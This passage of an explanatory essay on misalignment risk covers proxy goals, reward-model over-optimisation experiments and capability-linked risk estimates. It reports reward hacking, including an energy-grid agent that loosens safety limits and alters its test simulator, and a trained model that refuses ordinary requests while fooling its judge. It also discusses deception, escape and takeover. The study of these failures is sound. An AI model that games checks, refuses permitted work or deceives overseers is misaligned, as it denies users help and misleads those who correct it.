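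Testing the worst state directly would not help much, because the agent could be right about that exact state and still have its spike at a nearby one, where human value is almost as low.

The theorem describes what happens as *k* grows without limit. A thinner spike takes more power to find. Suppose a spike has a starting probability of one in a billion, and the agent gives it a value of 1 and every other state 0.9. The Boltzmann optimiser then needs a *k* of about 207 before the spike is as likely as all the other states combined. A limit on power could therefore protect people from a spike that no test had found. A 10-bit quantilizer could raise the probability of the spike in this example to at most about one in a million. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers as a possible alternative to agents that maximise.

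### The right ingredients in the wrong proportions

The third model covers Neth's point about proxies that leave nothing out. The agent cares about every attribute that people care about and always wants more of each, but it may trade them off differently. In an example from the paper with two attributes, *a* and *b*, people value 2*a* + *b*, while the agent values *a* + 2*b*.

How much this difference matters depends on which combinations of *a* and *b* are possible. If *a* and *b* can add up to at most 1, people would choose all *a*, which is worth 2 to them. The agent chooses all *b*, which is worth only 1 to them. If the squares of *a* and *b* can add up to at most 1, the agent chooses a mixture, and people get 1.79 out of a possible 2.24. The same error in the agent's values loses people half of the possible value in the first case and about a fifth in the second.

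Cross and colleagues identified the worst outcome this kind of agent can produce for any bounded set of possibilities. The agent always ends up on the frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling, because anywhere else it could still improve. They also showed that for any point on the frontier, some goal increases with every attribute and is highest at that point. The worst outcome is therefore the frontier point that people like least.

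An outcome on the frontier can still be very bad. In another of the paper's examples, a restaurant's agent buys ingredients and prepares meals, and its goal includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. One point on the frontier has the most meals and no satisfaction, and some goals that include both lead there. But the agent would not waste its budget and serve a few bad meals, because it could do better on both counts. The result can be the worst of all possible states only if the set of possibilities has an unusual shape, which the paper calls "not terribly natural".

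This answers part of Neth's criticism. The theorem covers every goal that increases with each attribute, including very complicated ones, whereas Neth suggested studying proxies that are simpler than human values. But simple proxies may not be much safer. If the set of possibilities is convex (its boundary has no dents), maximising a weighted sum of the attributes can reach almost any point on the frontier.

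### Are bad goals likely?

Cross and colleagues say they have proved only that catastrophic goals exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They describe their spiked goal as not particularly natural, and expect the most natural goals that pass a strict check to be well aligned. The risk sum multiplies the probability of each goal by the harm it would do, and their theorems address only the harm.

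To fill them in, somebody would have to say how likely training is to produce each possible goal. One option is to give simpler goals more probability, since there is some evidence that machine learning tends to produce simple functions. But this runs into the same problem as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Cross and colleagues point out that you can make the probability of any goal as high or low as you like by choosing the language used to describe the goals.

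A person designing a reward could easily make the mistake of rewarding an agent for something that is only a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at one intermediate goal, where it gives a small extra reward. Reaching this goal is useful for getting to something better, but an agent that maximises its average proxy reward stays there forever. Because this mistake is more natural than a spike, the example is better evidence that bad goals might arise in practice, though it doesn't show how likely they are.

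### How much a safe goal has to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues asked how much information about people's preferences a goal must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. Under their assumptions, any goal that contains less than a certain amount leads to catastrophe on average, which is a stronger claim than saying that some bad goal exists.

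The analysis covers only goals defined by outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. The designer fixes the goal in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the best plan for achieving the goal.

The result depends on an outcome's *attainability*, which is the highest probability with which an agent that fully understands its environment could bring about that outcome. The designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face, so the theorem averages attainability over all the possible environments. Even a very capable agent could almost never produce an outcome with an average attainability of one in a million.

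If *a* is the highest average attainability of any outcome, the theorem is:

bits needed ≥ (1/*a*) × *D*(threshold ‖ floor)

The *threshold* is the value below which the result counts as a catastrophe. The *floor* is the orthogonal value from the same researchers' other paper, plus half its standard deviation. The orthogonal value is what people could expect from an agent with a goal unrelated to their preferences. *D* is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability equal to the threshold and one with probability equal to the floor.

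Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the floor is 0.01. Then *D* is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. If no outcome has an average attainability above one in a million, a safe goal needs at least 2.3 million bits of information about what people value.

A simplified version of the model shows where the multiplication comes from. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe. Every outcome belongs at random to one of a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to write the goal without knowing which group that will be. The agent finds out and picks the outcome in that group that ranks highest under its goal. For the result to be safe half the time, the top-ranked outcome has to be safe in about half of the groups. With a random ranking, it would be safe in only 1% of them. Raising that share from 1% to half takes about 2.33 bits per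 group, or 2.33 million bits in total.

The 2.3 million bits amount to about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs, but all of them have to be information about what people value. If the designer supplies this information by saying which of two outcomes is better, each answer provides at most one bit, so it would take at least 2.3 million answers. If the highest attainability were one in a billion, it would take at least 2.3 billion.

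Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures. For a coding agent, they estimate that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the designer only needs to pick out *some* safe outcome, not describe one completely, and how much information that takes depends on how rare safe outcomes are. Lowering the floor from 0.01 to one in a million raises *D* only from 2.3 bits to about 9. The formula gives terabytes per outcome only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

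### Can a goal generalise?

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. But human preferences over similar outcomes are related. Someone who dislikes blackouts will dislike a million slightly different ones, and can rule them all out in one sentence.

Marklund and colleagues recognised this limitation and proved a second version of the theorem. It sorts outcomes into categories whose members all have the same value, and assumes independence only between categories. This version depends on how attainable a whole category is, meaning the highest probability with which the agent could produce any of its members.

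The effect of this change depends on how attainability varies within a category. Suppose each category contains a million outcomes, and each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable. If those chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one outcome in the category is attainable, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to less than 4. If the outcomes in a category are either all attainable or all unattainable, the category is no more likely to be attainable than a single outcome, and the bound stays at 2.3 million bits.

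Marklund and colleagues think the second case is closer to the truth, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. That assumption is reasonable for a cure for a disease, where a slight variation on an impossible treatment is probably impossible too. It is less convincing for a broad category such as "the electricity stays on", since a capable agent could nearly always find some way to keep it on.

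But the outcomes in a category that broad vary in value, as their energy-grid example illustrates. The coding agent's proxy rewards it for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit and the grid shuts itself down. The agent therefore loosens the limits and changes the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. The category "few outages and all tests passed" is easy to attain, but it includes a grid that is heading for a disastrous blackout.

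The designer could forbid changes to the simulator once somebody had thought of them. Marklund and colleagues accept that people can usually fix any particular failure like this, but argue that there are too many to list in advance. The theorem doesn't settle whether people can describe what they want in categories broad enough for an agent to attain reliably and narrow enough for everything in them to be acceptable. The figure of 2.3 million bits is therefore better read as an illustration of the problem than as an estimate for any real system.

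The result also applies only to agents that optimise a fixed goal. Developers today often train a system by reinforcement learning, stop early and deploy it without further learning, so the deployed system isn't explicitly optimising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a system might behave as though it were. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, they see promise in letting people correct the goal as the agent works.

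### Why a little optimisation can help

The same paper contains a more hopeful theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call "Goldilocks' Law". The agent starts by choosing at random among the plans that look best to somebody who knows nothing about the environment. It then moves towards plans that score well on its proxy, with a penalty based on KL divergence for moving away from the starting distribution. The best strategy under this penalty has the same form as the Boltzmann optimiser, with plans in place of states.

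There is always some proxy and some amount of optimisation that will do better on average than no optimisation, however few bits the designer can convey, as long as some of the starting plans sometimes turn out to be better than others. Marklund and colleagues proved this using a proxy that is a very faint copy of people's real values, hidden in random noise. With a small amount of optimisation, the effects of the noise cancel out on average, and the faint copy improves the expected outcome. They didn't show that every proxy has this property, or that the improvement would be large enough to notice.

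The calculation behind the proof also explains the railway result. As an optimiser of this kind gains power from zero, expected human value initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between human values and the agent's values under the starting probabilities. If the two tend to be high in the same states, a little optimisation helps. On the railway, the four states start out equally likely and the covariance is about −0.01, because the crash is the worst state for people and the best for the agent. Expected human value therefore falls from the start and never rises above its initial level, however much power this agent gains.

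A safer starting point changes this. Suppose a competent signaller has been running the junction, so that the crash has a 1% chance and each of the other three states has a 33% chance. The agent's values are the same as before, but under these probabilities their correlation with human values is 0.89. Applying the same formula gives these results:

| Power *k* | Expected human value | Chance of a crash |
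|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.73 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.16 | 82% |

Up to about *k* = 10, the agent improves the junction on average, because it mostly avoids the delays that people also dislike. But the chance of a crash rises throughout. A railway company that judged the agent by its average results would see steady improvement while crashes became nearly seven times as likely.

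*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point more generally. Maximising a proxy won't necessarily maximise what people value, even if the two correlate under ordinary conditions. Stronger optimisation doesn't always make things worse either, since its effect depends on the proxy, the available choices and the environment. In the railway example, the correlation determines whether the first bit of extra power helps, and the state the agent values most determines where it ends up. The company could estimate the correlation by watching the junction on ordinary days, but it would have to check the crash state itself to learn how the agent values it.

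The railway example also shows how the choice of power affects the risk sum. In the version with four equally likely states, harm is any shortfall below the starting value of 0.50. If there is a 90% chance that the agent is aligned and a 10% chance that it prefers the crash, the risk is 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.024 at *k* = 10 and 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.049 at *k* = 50. The expected human value, averaged over the two possible goals, is 0.81 in both cases. The extra power roughly doubles the risk without raising the expected value, because an aligned agent already does almost as well as it can at *k* = 10.

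## Experiments on optimising a learned reward

The models of imperfect goals predict that a little optimisation can help people but a lot can hurt them. Researchers can test this on language models by measuring how far optimisation has moved a model's answers from where they started, and checking whether the answers have improved. *Over-optimisation* means optimising a proxy so much that the thing it stood for gets worse.

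The usual proxy is a *reward model*, a language model that developers have altered to output a score instead of text. They train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then optimise a chatbot for high scores. Finding the point at which higher scores stop meaning better answers would take many more human judgements. To avoid collecting these, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

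### A gold standard and its imitators

This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It labelled the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as the better one. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies for the gold one.

They then optimised a language model against each proxy, both by best-of-n sampling, which keeps whichever of n answers the proxy scores highest, and by reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. With both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

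One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single questions are erratic like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

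### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation as the KL divergence between the optimised answers and the original model's answers. For best-of-n, you can calculate this divergence without running a model.

Give every answer a rank *v* between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the original model's answers that the proxy scores lower. A single answer is equally likely to land anywhere in this range. The best of *n* answers ranks below *v* only if all *n* do, which has probability *v*ⁿ. Differentiating this gives *n v*^(*n*−1), which is how many times likelier best-of-n makes an answer of rank *v*. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the answers that win:

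KL = ∫₀¹ *n v*^(*n*−1) ln(*n v*^(*n*−1)) d*v* = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The first term comes from the factor *n*, the most that any answer's probability can grow. The second term accounts for winners that rank below the top. It is their average value of ln *v*, which is −1/*n*, multiplied by *n* − 1. The result is in nats, which use natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Answers sampled | KL in nats | KL in bits | Worst-case bits |
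|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 2 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.65 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 8.56 | 10 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 14.43 | 15.87 |

The last column gives the worst-case limit, which is the logarithm of *n*. The two measures differ by at most 1.44 bits here, but they can differ by much more for other methods.

The formula assumes that no two answers tie. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats it as an upper bound. If a model had only two possible answers, each equally likely, picking the best of 1,024 samples could move it by at most 1 bit, whereas the formula gives 8.56. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a closer estimate that accounts for how likely the chosen answer was to begin with.

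### Where the gold score peaks

The gold scores followed simple curves when Gao and colleagues plotted them against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence in nats:

best-of-n: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

*R* is the gain in gold score. Roughly, *α* describes how much optimisation helps at first and *β* how quickly the benefit declines. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

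The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, where the gain is *α*²/4*β*. With the invented values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. The gain is 1 at the peak and falls to zero at *d* = 4, or 16 nats. Whatever the values, the gain from best-of-n falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. On the reinforcement learning curve, this happens at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

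Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers. They then sampled up to 60,000 and found that the curve still fitted, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement learning curve probably doesn't hold near a distance of zero, because its slope is infinite there.

Larger proxies led to better gold scores, and *β* fell smoothly as they grew. More training data helped too, although proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. If that held generally, a more capable model wouldn't over-optimise a given proxy any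 faster, but the experiment compared only two sizes.

### Why equal KL did not mean equal over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the peak and to fall from it. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the model produced by the previous step, and the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

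Much of that movement may not raise the proxy score. If training happens to make a model open every answer with a phrase it previously used once in 1,000 answers, this adds about 10 bits of KL divergence, even if the phrase affects neither reward model's score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter the model's behaviour a great deal while adding few bits. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between different methods.

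Garrabrant proposed counting only the smallest disturbance that would have done as well, to exclude this sort of waste. Gao and colleagues took a simpler approach, plotting the gold score against the proxy score, which both methods optimise. The two methods then looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak gold score. But each proxy has its own units, so researchers can't use this scale to compare models optimised against different proxies.

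The KL scale is also unreliable within a single method. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small language models on school maths problems. A second language model, the judge, provided the reward after seeing the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. Wang recorded the KL distance at which the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its starting level to 100%. A model with 0.5 billion parameters reached that point against a 3-billion-parameter judge after 5.0 to 7.3 nats. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, facing a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, needed 13.5 to 15.8 nats. The second range comes from only two runs, but the gap between the ranges is large.

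A regulator who learned that two models had each moved 10 bits from their starting points would therefore know little about which one had over-optimised. To interpret the figure, the regulator would also need to know the training method and the quality of the proxy, which optimisation power doesn't measure.

### Heavy and light tails

The kind of error in a proxy can matter even more than the number of errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treated the proxy score as the true value of an answer plus an error. They found that whether the usual KL penalty protects against that error depends on how quickly the probability of very large errors falls off. This probability falls at least exponentially if the error has *light* tails, as in a normal distribution, and more slowly than any exponential if it has *heavy* tails, as with large gains and losses on the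 stock market.

Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds *t* is 1/*t*³. An error above 1,000 then has a one-in-a-billion chance. If the optimised model gives such an answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy score rises by about 15 points, while its KL divergence from the original model is only 0.22 bits. If it instead gives one answer in every 100,000 with an error above a million, the average still rises by about 15 points, but the divergence falls to 0.0004 bits.

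Kwa and colleagues proved that when a proxy score is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score within any KL budget, however small. The model's true value hardly changes, because nearly all of its answers are the ones it would have given anyway. The term "catastrophic Goodhart" overstates the result, which is that people end up no better off than with the original model.

The same trick takes many more bits when the error is light-tailed. If the error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, 0.22 bits can raise its average by at most 0.55, and a rise of 15 would take about 162 bits. Very high scores are also less likely to come from error alone. If the true value and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of any rise in the proxy score is a rise in true value. Kwa and colleagues proved that with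 light tails, independent errors and no upper limit on true value, the true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues found a similar result without KL divergence, for an agent that picks at random from all the answers scoring above some threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value to what it was with no threshold. For a quantilizer with such a proxy, more bits of optimisation would loosen the limit on harm without bringing any benefit.

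### The tails of real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 passages written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, but the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous.

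Random sampling rarely finds extremes, so they also searched for text that would score as highly as possible. The best text they found was so unlike normal writing that getting the chat model to produce it 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats (about 19 bits) of optimisation, and would have raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is mildly reassuring, but the search could have missed higher-scoring text, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of the length they searched. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

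Kwa and colleagues think that if the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiments were light-tailed, the gold score most likely fell because the errors were not independent of the true value. One of their examples has a proxy that scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. All its tails are light, but the highest scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so strong optimisation selects mediocre answers. For the gold score to fall outright, answers with large positive errors must tend to be bad. Gao and colleagues suspected that this happens once optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were better might keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping.

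Developers could prevent catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward, but this can create a new misalignment. A trading program with capped rewards would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. Other researchers have changed the penalty instead. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* explains that a Rényi penalty is safer than a KL penalty because the best strategy raises an answer's probability only as a power of its reward, rather than exponentially. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) applies a similar idea when the model is answering questions, using the χ² divergence, which is closely related to the Rényi divergence of order 2.

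### Later work on choosing among answers

Several of the 2022 findings about best-of-n have held up. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, as selection gets stronger, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. When it rises and then falls, there is a single best amount of optimisation, and going beyond it lowers the true reward.

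Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the original design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 8,192 answers per question. They wanted to know how the best amount of optimisation depends on the proxy's training data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Their theory limits the gain in gold score to roughly:

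gain ∝ √min(*K*, ln *M*)

*K* is the KL divergence in nats and *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The square root of *K* matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. The other term arises because optimisation can't extract more information about people's preferences than the comparisons contain. With 300,000 comparisons, ln *M* is 12.6 nats, or about 18 bits, and optimising much further risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. (The full formula also allows for how far comparisons on one question help with another, which lowers this figure.)

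Under this rule, more data helps only slowly, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln *M*) by only about 40%. In the experiments, the peak gold scores fitted the predicted curve closely, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. The evidence against other slow-growing curves is weaker. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, ln *M* without the square root fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992.

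Aouad and colleagues got the same pattern from a second method, which reweights answers in the same way as the Boltzmann optimiser. This doesn't rebut the claim that KL divergence can't compare methods, because both methods chose from the same fixed pool of answers and neither trained the language model. Gao and colleagues saw KL divergence increase without a matching gain in reward when the language model was trained.

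A proxy's accuracy seems to matter most among the highest-value answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy there predicts over-optimisation better than average error does. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) degrades an exact measure of the true reward in controlled ways, and finds that overly generous scoring does more damage per unit of error than overly harsh scoring. Both results fit the railway example, in which one large overestimate was enough to cause a disaster.

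### Reinforcement learning with judges and rubrics

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, sometimes with a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. The gold score rises and then falls in this setting too. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. Similarly, when *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used one small model as the checker in training for mathematical reasoning, the training reward diverged from a much stronger model's judgements after about 450 rounds, and the training eventually collapsed. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), even methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model,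 get worse in much the same way at high KL divergence.

The initial benefit is less dependable. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used a proxy for good legal reasoning that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In Wang's maths experiments, none of the 12 pairings of model and judge gained more than 4 percentage points in average accuracy at any stage, although the judges accepted more and more answers. One accepted solution was correct until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judges caused its lack of progress in the other runs. The smaller model showed no clear gain with either reward.

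Better judges still help, as better proxies did in 2022. Wang found that, within a model family, training fooled larger judges to a lesser degree. Training a larger model does not solve the problem, since *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models of 14 and 32 billion parameters also exploited their judges. Replacing the proxy during training helps for a while. Gao and colleagues calculated that *k* rounds of fresh training data would add an amount proportional to ln *k* to the final gold score, so going from two rounds to four would add no more than going from one to two. The survey reports diminishing gains of this kind.

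The findings on KL penalties conflict. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that models trained on an ordinary proxy did much better with a penalty than without one. These two results can both hold if the unpenalised models had gone past their peak, since stopping early would then have helped them too. However, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues found that a penalty did not stop the decline.

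### When the gold standard fails

Liu and colleagues used a model with about 120 billion parameters as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some of these gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. With the immediate judges, the gold judge's scores again rose and then fell during training. Larger judges delayed the decline and raised the peak, but every model they trained ended up with high scores from its own judge and poor ones from the gold judge.

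With the reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers of one of the best-scoring models, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that led the judge to accept the refusal as correct. A plot of benefit against optimisation would not reveal this, and the proxy would appear to have become good enough. The trick also worked on other judges. On the creative writing part of a public benchmark, a judge from a different company rated the model's answers above those of a much stronger commercial system about 90% of the time.

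Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the difference between the two kinds of judge. An immediate judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with the gold judge slightly more closely than a reasoning judge with 4 billion did, yet only training with the reasoning judge produced a model that fooled the gold judge. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could actively manipulate a proxy, and thought their own models were too weak to do so. The model that fooled the gold judge had only 8 billion parameters.

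### A lower score is not a catastrophe

Even a trustworthy gold score measures only how good the answers are. In the medical experiment, the gold score averaged 28.2% late in training, 3 points below its peak. In the worst of Wang's pairings, a model that had solved 33% of its maths problems ended up solving 2%, while its judge accepted every answer. A failure like that would ruin a product, but it wouldn't hurt many people. None of these models had money, tools or access to anything outside the experiment. In the risk sum, the experiments track the harm from a few flawed goals with almost no affordances, and they don't estimate how likely a more dangerous goal is.

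Average scores could also miss a catastrophe. Aouad and colleagues tested their models on 128 questions, Wang on 200 and Liu and colleagues on 1,000. Those samples are large enough to find a peak in the average score, but too small to detect an answer's probability rising from one in a million to one in a thousand. The average could improve while the worst outcome became more likely, as in the railway junction example.

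A model may even become less dangerous as its gold score falls. If catastrophe takes extraordinary competence, as Marklund and colleagues argue, then a model that has forgotten how to do school arithmetic is unlikely to cause one. A dangerous system would have to stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal, whereas the over-optimised models in these experiments mostly became less competent.

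## Estimates of risk at rising levels of capability

Several people have tried to quantify the risk that a competent AI with the wrong goal would pose. An essay from Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control, gives estimates for specific levels of capability.

The essay measures capability by how much AI systems speed up AI research. Its guess is that the misalignment risk from systems that make this research three times faster is about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to about 5% for a tenfold speed-up, and to 25% for systems just capable enough to do the research without useful human help.

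"As bad as" means that you would accept a 0.25% chance of takeover to eliminate the misalignment risk from those systems. This puts smaller harms, such as sabotaged safety research, on the same scale as takeover, so the 25% figure is not the probability of an AI takeover.

The estimates also assume that the AI company makes no special effort to counter misalignment that isn't obvious, beyond what is useful for other reasons. They are therefore not forecasts. To reach full automation with no more risk than at a threefold speed-up, a company would need countermeasures that removed 99% of the risk.

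These figures are the author's estimates, not experimental results. The author calls them very uncertain and says they depend heavily on the systems' exact properties, which people will be able to inspect once the systems exist.

### Risk as a product

The author gives three reasons for the rise. One is that "egregious" misalignment, in which a system strategically deceives its developers and works against them, becomes more likely. More capable systems can probably do more reasoning that never appears in readable text, which makes such misalignment harder to detect or train out. The author also expects capability gains to come increasingly from methods that make misalignment more likely, such as reinforcement learning on long tasks.

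More capable systems will be given more access and freedom to act. At present, people check most of what AIs produce and keep them away from high-stakes work, mainly because the AIs aren't good enough to be worth trusting with it. A more capable misaligned system can also do more with whatever access it has. Sabotaging research unnoticed takes skill, and escaping the control of the company that developed it takes more. Taking over the world would require outcompeting humanity, even if the company had been completely reckless.

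The essay contains no formula, but its reasons fit a simple product:

*R*(*c*) = *m*(*c*) × *a*(*c*) × *d*(*c*)

Here *c* is capability and *m* is the probability of egregious misalignment. The variable *d* is the harm a misaligned system would do with unlimited affordances, as a share of the harm from takeover, and *a* is the fraction of that harm its actual affordances allow. Multiplying *a* by *d* gives *h*, the expected harm from a misaligned system as deployed. This is the sum over goals with all the bad goals grouped together.

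When a system becomes more capable, the risk falls only if *m* shrinks by a larger factor than *h* grows:

*m*₂/*m*₁ < *h*₁/*h*₂

If a step in capability quadruples the harm a misaligned system would do, the probability of misalignment must drop below a quarter of its former value for expected harm to fall, for example from 8% to less than 2%. If wider affordances account for one of the two doublings in harm, a company that kept the old affordances would only need to get the probability below 4%. Companies control affordances more directly than any other factor, although limiting them also removes some of the reason for building the system.

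The essay doesn't say how much of each estimate comes from *m* and how much from *h*. Dividing each estimate by an assumed probability of misalignment gives the implied harm, which the table shows as a share of the harm from takeover.

| Systems | Estimated risk | Harm if *m* is 5% | Harm if *m* is 25% | Harm if *m* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold speed-up | 0.25% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Tenfold speed-up | 5% | 100% | 20% | 10% |
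| Full automation | 25% | impossible | 100% | 50% |

If nothing is worse than takeover, the last estimate implies at least a 25% chance of misalignment. The estimates are otherwise consistent with different combinations of probability and harm. For example, the probability of misalignment could be 50% at every level while the harm rises a hundredfold, or it could rise from 5% to 50% while the harm rises tenfold. In the first case, a measure of what systems can do would be enough to rank them by risk.

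In the latter case, measuring capability would still be enough if all equally capable systems were equally likely to be misaligned. The author doesn't think they are, and believes that systems that reason in readable text pose substantially less risk. Two systems that speed up research equally could therefore pose very different risks.

Developers can test for some of the relevant properties using what the author calls "trustedness evaluations", which would assess whether a model is capable enough, especially at opaque reasoning, for egregious misalignment to be plausible. But the author expects the probability of egregious misalignment to pass 5% well before the overall risk passes 3%, unless models keep reasoning legibly. An alarm based on these tests would therefore go off early, while *h* was still small. The author now thinks the tests are more important for deciding which weaker models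 a company can trust than for deciding when to worry.

### When likelihood and severity both grow

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes a similar claim without giving numbers. Bengio and his co-authors argue that losing control of an AI becomes more likely as capability and computing power grow, because an AI needs skills such as hacking and deception to free itself. They argue that losing control also becomes more harmful, because an AI that can design bioweapons or operate robots can do more damage.

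Both of these effects belong to *h* in the product. Better hacking skills make an AI more likely to escape if it tries to, but they don't by themselves make it more likely to try. To support the claim that *m* also rises, Bengio and his co-authors cite theoretical work on advanced agents and experiments in which models trained with more computing power were more prone to deception. They still describe the likelihood of catastrophe as unknown, which is consistent because you can have reason to think a quantity is growing without knowing how large it is. They conclude that developers should take precautions rather than wait for an estimate.

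They also warn that efforts to detect deception may select for AIs that are good at hiding it. This is a problem for anyone who applies the rule about quadrupled harm to a measured rate of misalignment. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has a 36% chance of blatant misalignment, which people would catch quickly and would do 2% as much harm as takeover. It also has a 4% chance of concealed misalignment, which would do 10% as much. The risk is 0.36 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.10, or about 1.1%.

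Its successor would do four times as much harm in either case, but better testing has cut the chance of blatant misalignment to 4%. The total chance of misalignment has fallen from 40% to 8%, a fifth of what it was, which seems to satisfy the rule. But the risk has risen to 1.9%, because testing mostly removed the less harmful kind of misalignment, so the average harm from a misaligned system has grown more than eightfold rather than fourfold.

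Bengio and his co-authors want to reverse the trend of risk rising with capability by building systems that explain the world instead of pursuing goals in it. More computing power would bring such a system closer to the correct probabilities, so it ought to become safer as it improves. Nobody has yet shown that this research proposal works at scale.

### Why averages don't multiply

When both factors are uncertain, multiplying a best guess for each gives too low an estimate of risk if the factors tend to be high together. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, the chance of misalignment is 20% and the harm is 50% of the harm of takeover, so the risk is 10%. In the other, the figures are 2% and 10%, so the risk is 0.2%. The mean risk is 5.1%, but multiplying the mean chance of misalignment (11%) by the mean harm (30%) gives 3.3%.

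The missing 1.8 percentage points are the covariance of the two factors. If the high chance of misalignment were instead paired with the low harm, the mean risk would be 1.5% and multiplying the averages would overstate it.

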